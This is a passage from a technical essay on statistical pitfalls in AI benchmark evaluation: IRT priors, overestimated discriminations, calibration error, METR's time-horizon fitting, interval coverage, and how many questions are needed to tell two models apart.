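py-irt also offers hierarchical priors, which learn the mean and spread of the abilities and difficulties from the data. The tutorial adds a log-normal discrimination to this version and fits it to another simulated dataset. The true abilities run from −2.1 to 3.7, but the estimates run from −4.6 to 12.5, about three times the range. The 2PL's unit is arbitrary, so a scale three times as wide fits the answers equally well if every discrimination is a third as large. An evaluator who then scored a new model with a standard normal prior would shrink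 it as if the prior's standard deviation were only a third of the intended value. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) also learns the means and spreads, but its priors on them have a width of 1, which leaves the scale less room to drift.

Stronger priors also distort estimates. A prior on question difficulty can shrink strong models' scores even when there is no prior on their ability. With 30 source models and a standard normal prior on difficulty, a question of difficulty 2 gets an estimate of about 1.55. A new model with an even chance of solving each of 20 such questions would then get a maximum-likelihood ability estimate of about 1.55 instead of 2. With a prior variance of 3, the ability estimate would be 1.82.

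A prior on discrimination pulls the question weights toward one another. If the prior is narrow enough, all the weights become equal and the 2PL becomes the Rasch model. The prior can change the ranking on a fixed subset because it changes the weights, unlike a shared prior on ability in the 2PL.

### Choosing the questions that look most discriminating

An evaluator who selects the questions with the highest estimated discriminations tends to select questions whose discriminations are overestimated. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, all with a true discrimination of 1, and 75 source models have answered them. The estimates have a standard error of about 0.3. The 20 questions with the highest estimates have an average estimated discrimination of about 1.73, although their true discrimination is 1, like that of the rest.

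If those 20 questions have difficulty 0 and a model gets 18 right, the errors affect its score as follows.

| | True discrimination of 1 | Estimated discrimination of 1.73 |
|---|---|---|
| ML ability | 2.20 | 1.27 |
| Reported standard error | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Prior's share of the total information | 36% | 16% |
| MAP ability, standard normal prior | 1.54 | 1.09 |

The ability estimate falls because, with discriminations that high, a model would need an ability only modestly above the questions' difficulty to get 18 right. The reported 95% interval around the ML estimate runs from 0.43 to 2.11, which excludes 2.20. The prior also gets too little weight, because the answers appear to contain three times as much information as they actually do.

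A comparison between two models on the same subset would still be valid despite this error, because the difference in their ML estimates and the standard error of that difference shrink by the same factor. The error does harm when the evaluator compares the estimate with a pass mark, a prior, or abilities measured on other questions.

Psychometricians call this problem capitalization on chance. *Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Olea, Barrada and colleagues, 2012) measured it by simulating tests under the 3PL, with 500 to 2,000 test takers for calibration. Adaptive tests select informative questions, and their estimated precision was up to 40% too high across broad ranges of ability. The problem was worse with fewer test takers for calibration and with a higher ratio of available questions to questions used. The highest ratio tested was about 39 to 1, with 788 questions available for a 20-question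 test. Cutting MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 gives a ratio of 140 to 1, and the calibration usually uses far fewer than 500 source models.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* measured the exaggeration on language models. The researchers split their models into two halves of at most 96 and calibrated the questions separately on each. They then checked how much of the discrimination of the 25 most discriminating questions in the first half remained in the second. Without priors, 28% remained on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, averaged over ten splits. With a log-normal prior on discrimination and a normal prior on the intercept (−ab, the log odds of success at an ability of 0), 68% and 76% remained. The priors therefore removed much of the exaggeration, but the selected questions' discriminations were still considerably overstated.

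Olea and colleagues describe a remedy that Willse tested in 2002. The questions are calibrated twice, with one set of estimates used to choose questions and the other to score them. The chance errors that got a question selected then don't carry over into the scoring. This is hard for AI evaluators, who would have to split an already small group of source models between the two calibrations. Willse got the best results by choosing questions based on difficulty alone.

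### How many source models are enough

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested whether IRT software designed for human exams works on benchmark data, which has fewer test takers and many more questions. They took question parameters and ability distributions from six language-model benchmarks and simulated answers under three IRT models, in 18,000 conditions altogether. They then compared four estimation tools:

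- marginal maximum likelihood, which averages over an assumed distribution of abilities
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws random samples from the posterior
- variational inference, py-irt's method, which approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution
- a pair of neural networks, one for the models and one for the questions

The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, and the methods that could handle them sometimes gave unreliable rankings and question parameters when there were few source models or their abilities weren't normally distributed.

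Other comparisons show the same trade-off. Lalor and Rodriguez found that mirt, a widely used R package, couldn't reliably fit a Rasch model to more than 1,000 questions, while py-irt fitted more than 100,000 in under a minute. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that mirt failed in simulations with 2,000 and 5,000 questions, but that py-irt's estimates were substantially less accurate than those of the other methods. Adding source models improved the estimates of the question parameters but barely changed the accuracy of the ability estimates.

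The number of models needed therefore depends on which parameters the evaluator uses. Given the standard errors above, 30 well-spread models can give usable difficulty estimates, but an evaluator who selects or weights questions by discrimination may need several hundred.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) argues that 12 models are enough to estimate difficulty. The researchers removed one model at a time and recalibrated. The new difficulties had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the original ones on every benchmark. But the two sets of estimates share 11 of their 12 models, so they would agree closely anyway. If each difficulty were the average of 12 random numbers, the averages after removing one number would still have a correlation of 0.96 with the originals. Calibrating on two separate groups of models, as in the AdvBench and HarmBench experiment,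 is a much stronger test.

When the source models' abilities are clustered, the gaps between clusters make question difficulty hard to estimate. Suppose 24 source models have an ability of −0.5, six have an ability of 2, and a question has a discrimination of 4. Whether its difficulty is 0.5 or 1, nearly all the strong models will solve it and nearly all the weak ones will fail. In both cases, the expected number of exceptions among the 30 models is less than one. We can't distinguish the two difficulties from these data, so the assumed distribution of abilities has a large influence on the estimate. A new model whose ability lies in the gap will get an unreliable score. Semiparametric IRT models estimate the shape of the ability distribution instead of assuming it is normal, but this doesn't add responses from source models in the gap.

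### Adding calibration error to the standard error

An analyst can add the uncertainty about the questions to the ability estimate's standard error. In the Rasch model, if the difficulty errors are independent, the variance becomes approximately

1/I + Σ (Iⱼ/I)² × Var(b̂ⱼ)

Here Iⱼ is the information from question j and I is the total. The first term is the usual variance of the maximum-likelihood estimate. The second is the variance added by error in the estimated difficulties, with the most weight on the most informative questions. For an average model and 20 questions of difficulty 0, with difficulties estimated from 30 source models, the two terms are 0.200 and 0.008.

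In *The Impact of Fallible Item Parameter Estimates on Latent Trait Recovery*, Cheng and Yuan (2010) derived a correction of this kind for the 2PL. They tested it in a simulation with 40 questions from a national math exam, calibrated on 200 or 2,000 test takers. They scored new test takers by maximum likelihood and assigned an ability of 4 to perfect scores. The table compares the usual standard error with the actual spread of the estimates.

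| True ability | Actual spread, 2,000 for calibration | Usual standard error | Actual spread, 200 for calibration | Usual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

The usual standard error is accurate in the middle of the scale but much too small for strong test takers. At an ability of 2, the correction raises it to 0.81 for both calibration samples. The gap may arise because the hardest question has a difficulty of only 0.8, which makes perfect scores common and the large-sample formula inaccurate. This is more likely than Cheng and Yuan's explanation, calibration error, because the spread at that ability is the same with ten times as many test takers for calibration.

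The simulation also misses part of the calibration error. Cheng and Yuan describe one calibration for each sample size, so everyone with the same ability is scored with the same wrong parameters. Those errors shift the group's average score without increasing the spread around it. Similarly, errors in the question parameters of a fixed benchmark subset can bias every model's score without making the scores look noisy.

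*Laplace-PSN-IRT* adds Bayesian uncertainty to PSN-IRT, the neural method in Jiang and colleagues' comparison. PSN-IRT, introduced in *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), gives each question a difficulty, a discrimination, a guessing floor and a ceiling on the success rate. The extension approximates the posterior of each network's last layer with a normal distribution centered on the fitted values and wider where the fit constrains them less.

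The data cover 12 models and 29,309 questions. Only two of the 66 pairs of models differed in ability with more than 95% posterior probability. But the ability intervals leave out uncertainty about the questions, because the method holds the question parameters fixed when it computes the ability posterior. Likewise, it holds the abilities fixed when it computes the difficulty posterior. Ability intervals this wide are surprising for models that have each answered thousands of questions, and they may result more from the approximation than from a lack of data.

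Including more of the uncertainty made the predictions worse. The average gap between predicted probabilities and actual success rates on held-out answers was about 0.05 when only ability was treated as uncertain, 0.08 when only difficulty was, and between 0.18 and 0.26 when both difficulty and discrimination were. Uncertainty in the log odds of success, a(θ − b), pulls the average prediction toward 50%. If the log odds are exactly 2, the probability is 88%, but if they have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, the average probability is about 72%. The final version therefore treats discrimination as known, even though it is the parameter most exposed to overestimation.

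Uncertainty about difficulty affects the choice of questions. The next table gives Kendall's τ between the ability ranking from a subset and the ranking from all the questions. The random column shows the averages from two sets of 20 draws.

| Questions | Highest estimated information | Information averaged over difficulty | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.86 to 0.87 |
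| 100 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.89 to 0.93 |
| 200 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 400 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.97 to 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.99 to 1.00 |

With 100 or more questions, averaging over the uncertain difficulties improves results considerably, but random questions do even better. The researcher says this reference ranking is easy to recover, which explains why random questions work well but not why selected ones fail. Selected questions probably fail because Fisher information depends on ability. At the strongest model's ability, 88% of the questions have almost no estimated information, so questions chosen for one ability level may provide little information about models at other levels.

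### Predicting difficulty from the question itself

An evaluator can also estimate difficulty without collecting more answers, by training a program to predict it from the question's text. Sang Truong and colleagues at Stanford, who added adaptive testing to HELM, call this amortized evaluation, because it spreads the work of the original calibration over all the later questions. They first fitted a Rasch model to the answers of 183 language models to more than 78,000 questions from 22 datasets, and they published the difficulties.

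The fit had an average AUC of 0.83 on held-out answers. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is a good result, but AUC, like a rank correlation, depends only on the order of the predictions, so we can't use it to tell whether the calibration shrank the difficulties too far.

A text-based prediction can serve as the prior mean for a question's difficulty. If difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.7 with the predictions, the prediction errors have a standard deviation of about 1.07. For a question of average difficulty, such a prediction gives about as much information as the answers of four source models. This helps when no model has tried the question, but adds little once 30 models have answered it.

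Prediction errors may also be similar for similar questions. If the errors on 20 questions are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 0.24. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.62, larger than the 0.45 standard error from the answers.

### The penalty in METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks that a model can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length, in human working time, of a task that it would complete half the time. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

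P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human needs to do the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope of the curve. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, points out that this is almost a 2PL. Ability is log h and difficulty is log t, but the slope is a property of the model instead of the task.

Until March 3, 2026, METR's fit contained a penalty that METR describes as a mistake. The software chose h and β to maximize

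10 × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

The penalty therefore applied to the slope, not the horizon. It has the same form as a normal prior centered at zero, and it made every curve flatter than the data warranted.

A flatter curve affects strong and weak models differently. The next example keeps each model's success rate on two-hour tasks fixed and lowers the slope from 1 to 0.8.

| Success rate on two-hour tasks | Horizon | Slope 1 | Slope 0.8 |
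|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (strong model) | 50% | 4 h 40 min | 5 h 46 min |
| | 80% | 1 h 10 min | 1 h 1 min |
| 30% (weak model) | 50% | 51 min | 42 min |
| | 80% | 13 min | 7 min |

On a flatter curve, it takes a longer task to lower the strong model's success rate from 70% to 50%, and a shorter one to raise the weak model's from 30% to 50%. METR found that in its own results the penalty had likewise raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak models, and had generally lowered the 80% horizons of all models. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the penalty had inflated them by up to 25%. A penalty that shrinks the slope toward zero can therefore raise a capability score, while a prior on ability centered at the average would have lowered the same models' scores.

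The strongest models were the most affected because few tasks are long enough to challenge them. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. For a model near the top of this range, the horizon depends heavily on the slope, which in turn depends heavily on much shorter tasks.

METR demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon, at 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to nine hours, even though the change only added successes. Removing the model's occasional failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

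Errors in the task lengths also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. Errors as large as those in the guesses would flatten a slope of 1 to about 0.85. The lengths of the longest tasks are also likely to be overestimated, which raises the horizons of the strongest models further. To estimate the combined effect, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to no noise. This reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, although METR considers the correction very uncertain.

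The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect predictor of its difficulty for AI, so the reanalysis lets each task's difficulty differ from what its length predicts. It finds that 80% horizons are about a tenth as long for a randomly chosen task of a given length as for one of typical difficulty. A statistician who works with METR built a similar Bayesian model, and its 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's published figures. The statistician suggests that the two analyses differ because the reanalysis treats noise in guessed task lengths as real variation in difficulty.

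METR also tested shrinking each model's slope toward the average slope instead of toward zero. Predictions for task families left out of the fit improved as the shrinkage grew stronger and were best when all models had the same slope. With a common slope, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was a little over eight hours, and correcting for noise in the task lengths lowered it by only 6%.

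## Uncertainty intervals and telling two models apart

The prior affects both an ability estimate and the uncertainty interval around it. A 95% posterior interval contains the true ability 95% of the time when averaged over abilities drawn from the prior, but for a model far from the prior mean, it can exclude the true ability almost every time.

### What a posterior interval promises

The usual posterior interval leaves 2.5% of the posterior probability on each side. If the prior and the IRT model are correct, it contains the true ability of 95% of test takers with any given result, and therefore of 95% of the whole population. But its coverage, the share of repeated tests in which it contains a test taker's true ability, isn't 95% at every ability. For a test taker far from the prior mean, coverage can be arbitrarily close to zero, and these outliers are often the cases of greatest concern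 (Hoff 2022, *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals*).

The normal approximation shows how quickly coverage falls. Let s be the standard error of the maximum likelihood (ML) estimate, τ the prior's standard deviation, and λ the weight on the test result. The posterior interval extends 1.96 × √λ × s on each side of the shrunken estimate. At distance d from the prior mean, that estimate has a bias of (1 − λ)d and a standard deviation of λs, so the coverage is

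Φ(1.96/√λ − sd/τ²) − Φ(−1.96/√λ − sd/τ²)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The table uses τ = 1. The standard errors of 0.75 and 0.15 are those for 90% right answers on 20 and 500 questions of difficulty 0 and discrimination 1.

| Distance from prior mean | Standard error 1 | Standard error 0.75 | Standard error 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 95% |
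| 1 | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 78% | 83% | 94% |
| 3 | 41% | 58% | 93% |
| 4 | 11% | 29% | 91% |

An exact calculation for the 20-question subset shows worse coverage for very capable models. After a perfect score, a standard normal prior gives an ability interval from 1.12 to 3.47, which corresponds to a success rate of 75% to 97%. No other score gives a higher upper limit. The interval therefore never includes a true success rate of 98%, even though a model with that rate answers all 20 questions correctly in two out of three tests.

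More source models would not solve this. Hoff distinguishes the average ability of everyone with a given score from the ability of one person with that score. With enough test takers, an analyst can estimate the average almost exactly, but the interval for one person stays wide unless that person answers more questions.

*Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage* (Yu and Hoff, 2016) constructs intervals that use information about the population and still have the same coverage for every group. Each interval contains every value that a statistical test fails to reject, and the prior only affects how the test divides its 5% error rate between high and low results. A bad prior therefore widens the interval without lowering its coverage. Hoff applied the method to household radon levels in 82 Minnesota counties, and it gave narrower intervals than the standard method in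 77 of them. The standard intervals were 30% wider on average. The coverage guarantee assumes normally distributed measurements, so it would not hold exactly for a near-perfect score on 20 questions.

On very short tests, the interval matters more than the choice of estimate. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) scores 1,000 people on a test of five easy questions, using an ability scale from 0 to 1. For the 298 people who answered every question correctly, the posterior mean is 0.67, the mode is 0.75 and the maximum likelihood estimate is 1.00. The posterior standard deviation is 0.18, so none of the three estimates means much without an interval.

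### Intervals for plain accuracy

An evaluator who reports accuracy has a similar problem. The usual interval is p ± 1.96 standard errors, where p is the observed accuracy, n is the number of questions, and the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). After 20 right answers out of 20, the standard error is zero, so the interval has no width. The table compares this interval with some alternatives. The last row gives the ability interval as a success rate.

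| 95% interval | 18 of 20 right | 20 of 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.77 to 1.03 | 1.00 to 1.00 |
| Wilson | 0.70 to 0.97 | 0.84 to 1.00 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.68 to 0.99 | 0.83 to 1.00 |
| Uniform prior on accuracy | 0.70 to 0.97 | 0.84 to 1.00 |
| Standard normal prior on ability | 0.65 to 0.94 | 0.75 to 0.97 |

The Wilson interval uses the standard error at each candidate accuracy instead of the observed one, so it doesn't shrink to zero width after a perfect score. The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. The uniform prior treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. On the ability scale, for questions of difficulty 0, it equals Birnbaum's logistic prior, which has a standard deviation of 1.81. It therefore gives more probability to very high abilities than a standard normal prior does.

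For a model with a true accuracy of 90%, the normal approximation interval contains the true accuracy in 88% of 20-question tests, and the Wilson interval contains it in 96%. Almost all of the normal approximation's misses occur when the model gets a perfect score.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using the normal approximation for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this approximation for large samples. They simulated 80,000 benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions, with true accuracies drawn at random between 0 and 1. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed answers, also fell short. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform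 prior had coverage close to 95% at every benchmark size, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either.

The uniform prior was guaranteed to do well on average because the researchers drew the simulated accuracies from that same distribution. When they instead used accuracies clustered in a narrow range, such as around 83%, the Bayesian intervals were too wide, but this problem faded as the number of questions grew. They did not test a prior that was too narrow or centered too low, which is the danger when scoring a new, stronger model.

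### Where the variation comes from

How wide an interval should be also depends on what it describes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST as AI 800-3, argues for explicit statistical models of benchmark results. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, evaluators should say whether they are estimating benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, or generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

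The usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy, because it includes variation from which questions were chosen for the benchmark. When a subset is used to predict the full-benchmark score, the appropriate standard error falls between these two cases. If the evaluator draws n of N questions at random, the variance from the choice of questions is multiplied by about 1 − n/N, so 96% of it remains with 20 of 500 questions.

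NIST also recommends considering generalized linear mixed models. In their simplest form, these resemble a Rasch model in which question difficulties follow a common distribution, which pulls the difficulty estimates toward that distribution's mean. In a study of 22 language models, they gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to plain averages, but with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the questions, which NIST advises evaluators to disclose.

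These models can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For a random set of n questions, each asked K times, the variance of the average score is

(V_questions + V_answers/K) / n

V_questions is the variance of the model's success rate across questions, and V_answers is the average variance of its answers to the same question. For a model with 90% accuracy, the two add up to 0.09. If they are equal, asking 20 questions once each gives a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. With 200 attempts, asking each of those 20 questions ten times lowers the standard error to 5.0 points, while asking 200 different questions once each lowers it to 2.1. Repeated runs are therefore most useful when the evaluator has no more questions to ask.

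Many evaluators run a benchmark several times and report the spread between runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, warns that this spread leaves out V_questions, the variance from the choice of questions, because each run uses the same ones. Likewise, scores on a fixed subset can be stable from run to run and still be several points away from the full-benchmark score.

Questions from a common source add less information than the same number of questions from different sources. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small math model on GSM-Symbolic, which creates many variants of each problem from a template. The standard deviation of the model's scores was 2.7 percentage points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. The usual interval was about 13.5 points wide in both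 cases, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of problems per template and ρ is the correlation between problems from the same template. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, so the 100 problems from ten templates gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. In SWE-bench Verified, where tasks come from 12 software repositories, the effect was much smaller. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

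Calibration of the questions is a third source of error in an ability estimate, and the usual standard error also leaves it out. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has developed HiBayES, a hierarchical Bayesian framework that models repetitions, questions and subject areas together. Such a model can widen an interval to reflect variation at each level, but it adds no new responses to the data.

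A prior on ability reduces the effects of luck with questions and randomness in answers, because it shrinks extreme results toward the prior mean whatever caused them. It does little to correct calibration error. If every difficulty in a subset is 0.3 too high, a weight of 0.83 on the test result still leaves the ability estimate 0.25 too high. The prior also gets too little weight if the analyst assumes that correlated questions are independent. For an average model on the 20-question subset, the prior should get 28% of the weight if the residuals have a correlation of 0.05, but assuming independence gives it 17%.

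### How far apart two models must be

Many evaluations are meant to show which of two models is better, but a method can predict individual scores well and still be unable to show this. Maia Polo and colleagues found an average error of about two percentage points with 100 questions. If these errors are normally distributed and independent, the method will correctly rank two models that are two points apart only 71% of the time. Errors that affect both models equally would cancel, which would raise this figure.

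*How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measures how far apart two models' scores must be for a small benchmark subset to rank them reliably. It groups pairs of models by the gap between their full-benchmark scores, in steps of half a percentage point, and calculates how often the subset ranks the better model first at each gap. The subset's minimum detectable difference is the smallest gap at which this happens at least 80% of the time. The paper compares four selection methods and two kinds of random sampling, using 366 models for MMLU and 470 for the other benchmarks, and averages the results over 50 random splits.

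With ten questions, the best method was Anchor Points, which groups questions by the source models' confidence in their answers. It consistently ranked two models only when they were at least 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The gap had to be at least 3 points on MMLU, 6.5 on the science benchmark GPQA, and 6 on BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (though the paper's abstract gives 4). On MMLU, tinyBenchmarks needed a gap of 12.5 points and random questions needed 20.

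Distinguishing similar models often took about 250 questions. With that many, the minimum detectable difference was two points or less for every method on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BIG-bench Hard, and random sampling was competitive with the other methods. Anchor Points became the worst method at 1,000 questions, probably because nearly half its clusters contained a single question while a few represented a large part of the benchmark.

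The limits matter most when the models are similar. Yauney and colleagues compared 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, every method needed a gap of at least five points to rank two models consistently, but 51% of the pairs were closer than that. With 1,000 questions, most methods needed a gap of two points, and 21% of the pairs were still too close.

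An 80% chance of the right order is also a weak standard, since a coin flip is right half the time. Under a normal approximation, reaching 80% requires a true gap of only 0.84 standard errors. A conventional study with an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level requires a gap of 2.8 standard errors, which takes about 11 times as many questions for the same true difference. The table assumes random questions from a very large benchmark and two models that disagree on 20% of them.

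| True gap | Questions for the right order 80% of the time | Questions for a significant difference 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 56 | 620 |
| 3.5 points | 115 | 1,270 |
| 2 points | 353 | 3,920 |

### Why a shared prior can't separate them

On a fixed subset whose items have no guessing floor, a shared prior doesn't change the order of the models. It therefore can't raise the share of pairs ranked correctly, and can only change how confident the evaluator should be in the order.

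If one model answers 18 of 20 questions correctly and another answers 15, the maximum likelihood estimate of the gap between them is 1.10, with a standard error of 0.91. Under a normal approximation with a flat prior, the probability that the first model is better is 89%. A standard normal prior shrinks the gap to 0.66 and its standard error to 0.67, which lowers the probability to 84%. The lower figure is more accurate if both models are typical of the population.

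Bowyer and colleagues recommend reporting this kind of probability, which a Bayesian analysis provides directly. Their Bayesian method for comparing two models on the same questions also estimates how strongly the models' answers are correlated. In their simulations, its intervals had much better coverage on small benchmarks than those from the non-Bayesian methods they tested.

### What adds information

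More questions help in every case, but an evaluator can also learn more from the same questions by comparing the two models' answers one by one. If the questions happen to be easy, both models benefit, and the difference between their scores changes less than either score. The variance of the difference for one question is

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

so the more similarly the models respond to the same questions, the more precise the comparison. Only the questions on which they disagree say which one is better. In the example with 18 and 15 right answers, the first model might get everything right that the second does, plus three more. If the models were equally good, all three disagreements would favor the first with probability 1/8. If they disagreed on seven questions instead, the first would win at least five with probability 23%. Even in the best case, 20 questions are weak evidence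 for a gap of 15 percentage points.

An adaptive test gives the models different questions, so this paired comparison is largely limited to fixed subsets. Pairing may improve less on comparing IRT scores than on comparing separate accuracies, since the IRT model already accounts for each question's difficulty.

Pairing works best with repeated runs, because pairing reduces the noise from the choice of questions and averaging repeated runs reduces the noise from randomness in the answers. Wang gives the example of models that solve about half of the 164 questions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. With one run each and no pairing, two such models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

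Repeated runs help more when more of the noise comes from randomness in the answers. When Wang compared two training runs from the same starting point on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from the choice of questions was about a sixth as large as the standard error from randomness in the answers. Averaging 36 attempts per task would cut the total standard error to about a quarter.

A right-or-wrong mark on a long task gives the evaluator at most one bit of information after hours of work. Partial credit would give more, provided it measures the same ability. On multiple-choice questions, an evaluator can sometimes record the probability that the model assigns to the correct option. If that probability is 0.7, a sampled answer is right 70% of the time, and its score has a variance of 0.21. Recording 0.7 as the score removes this randomness, much as averaging over unlimited repeated answers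 would.

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* extends the 2PL to answers recorded as probabilities, which is called fractional-response IRT. The probability replaces the 1 or 0 for a right or wrong answer in the log-likelihood. In simulations with 100 models and 100 questions, probability answers gave more precise ability estimates than right-or-wrong answers. The researchers chose how noisy the simulated probabilities were, so the size of the gain may not apply to real models. Adding right-or-wrong answers to precise probabilities sometimes increased the error, because the method gave both kinds equal weight.

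Mixing right-or-wrong answers with probabilities can also bias a comparison. For 22 models with both kinds of MMLU record, right-or-wrong answers tended to give higher ability estimates than probabilities did. If a model assigns 0.6 to the correct option and always picks its most probable answer, it scores 0.6 when scored by probability and 1 when scored right or wrong. Evaluators therefore need to score both models in the same format, but many commercial interfaces don't reveal the probabilities. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, so the probability of the correct option right after the question isn't available for them either.
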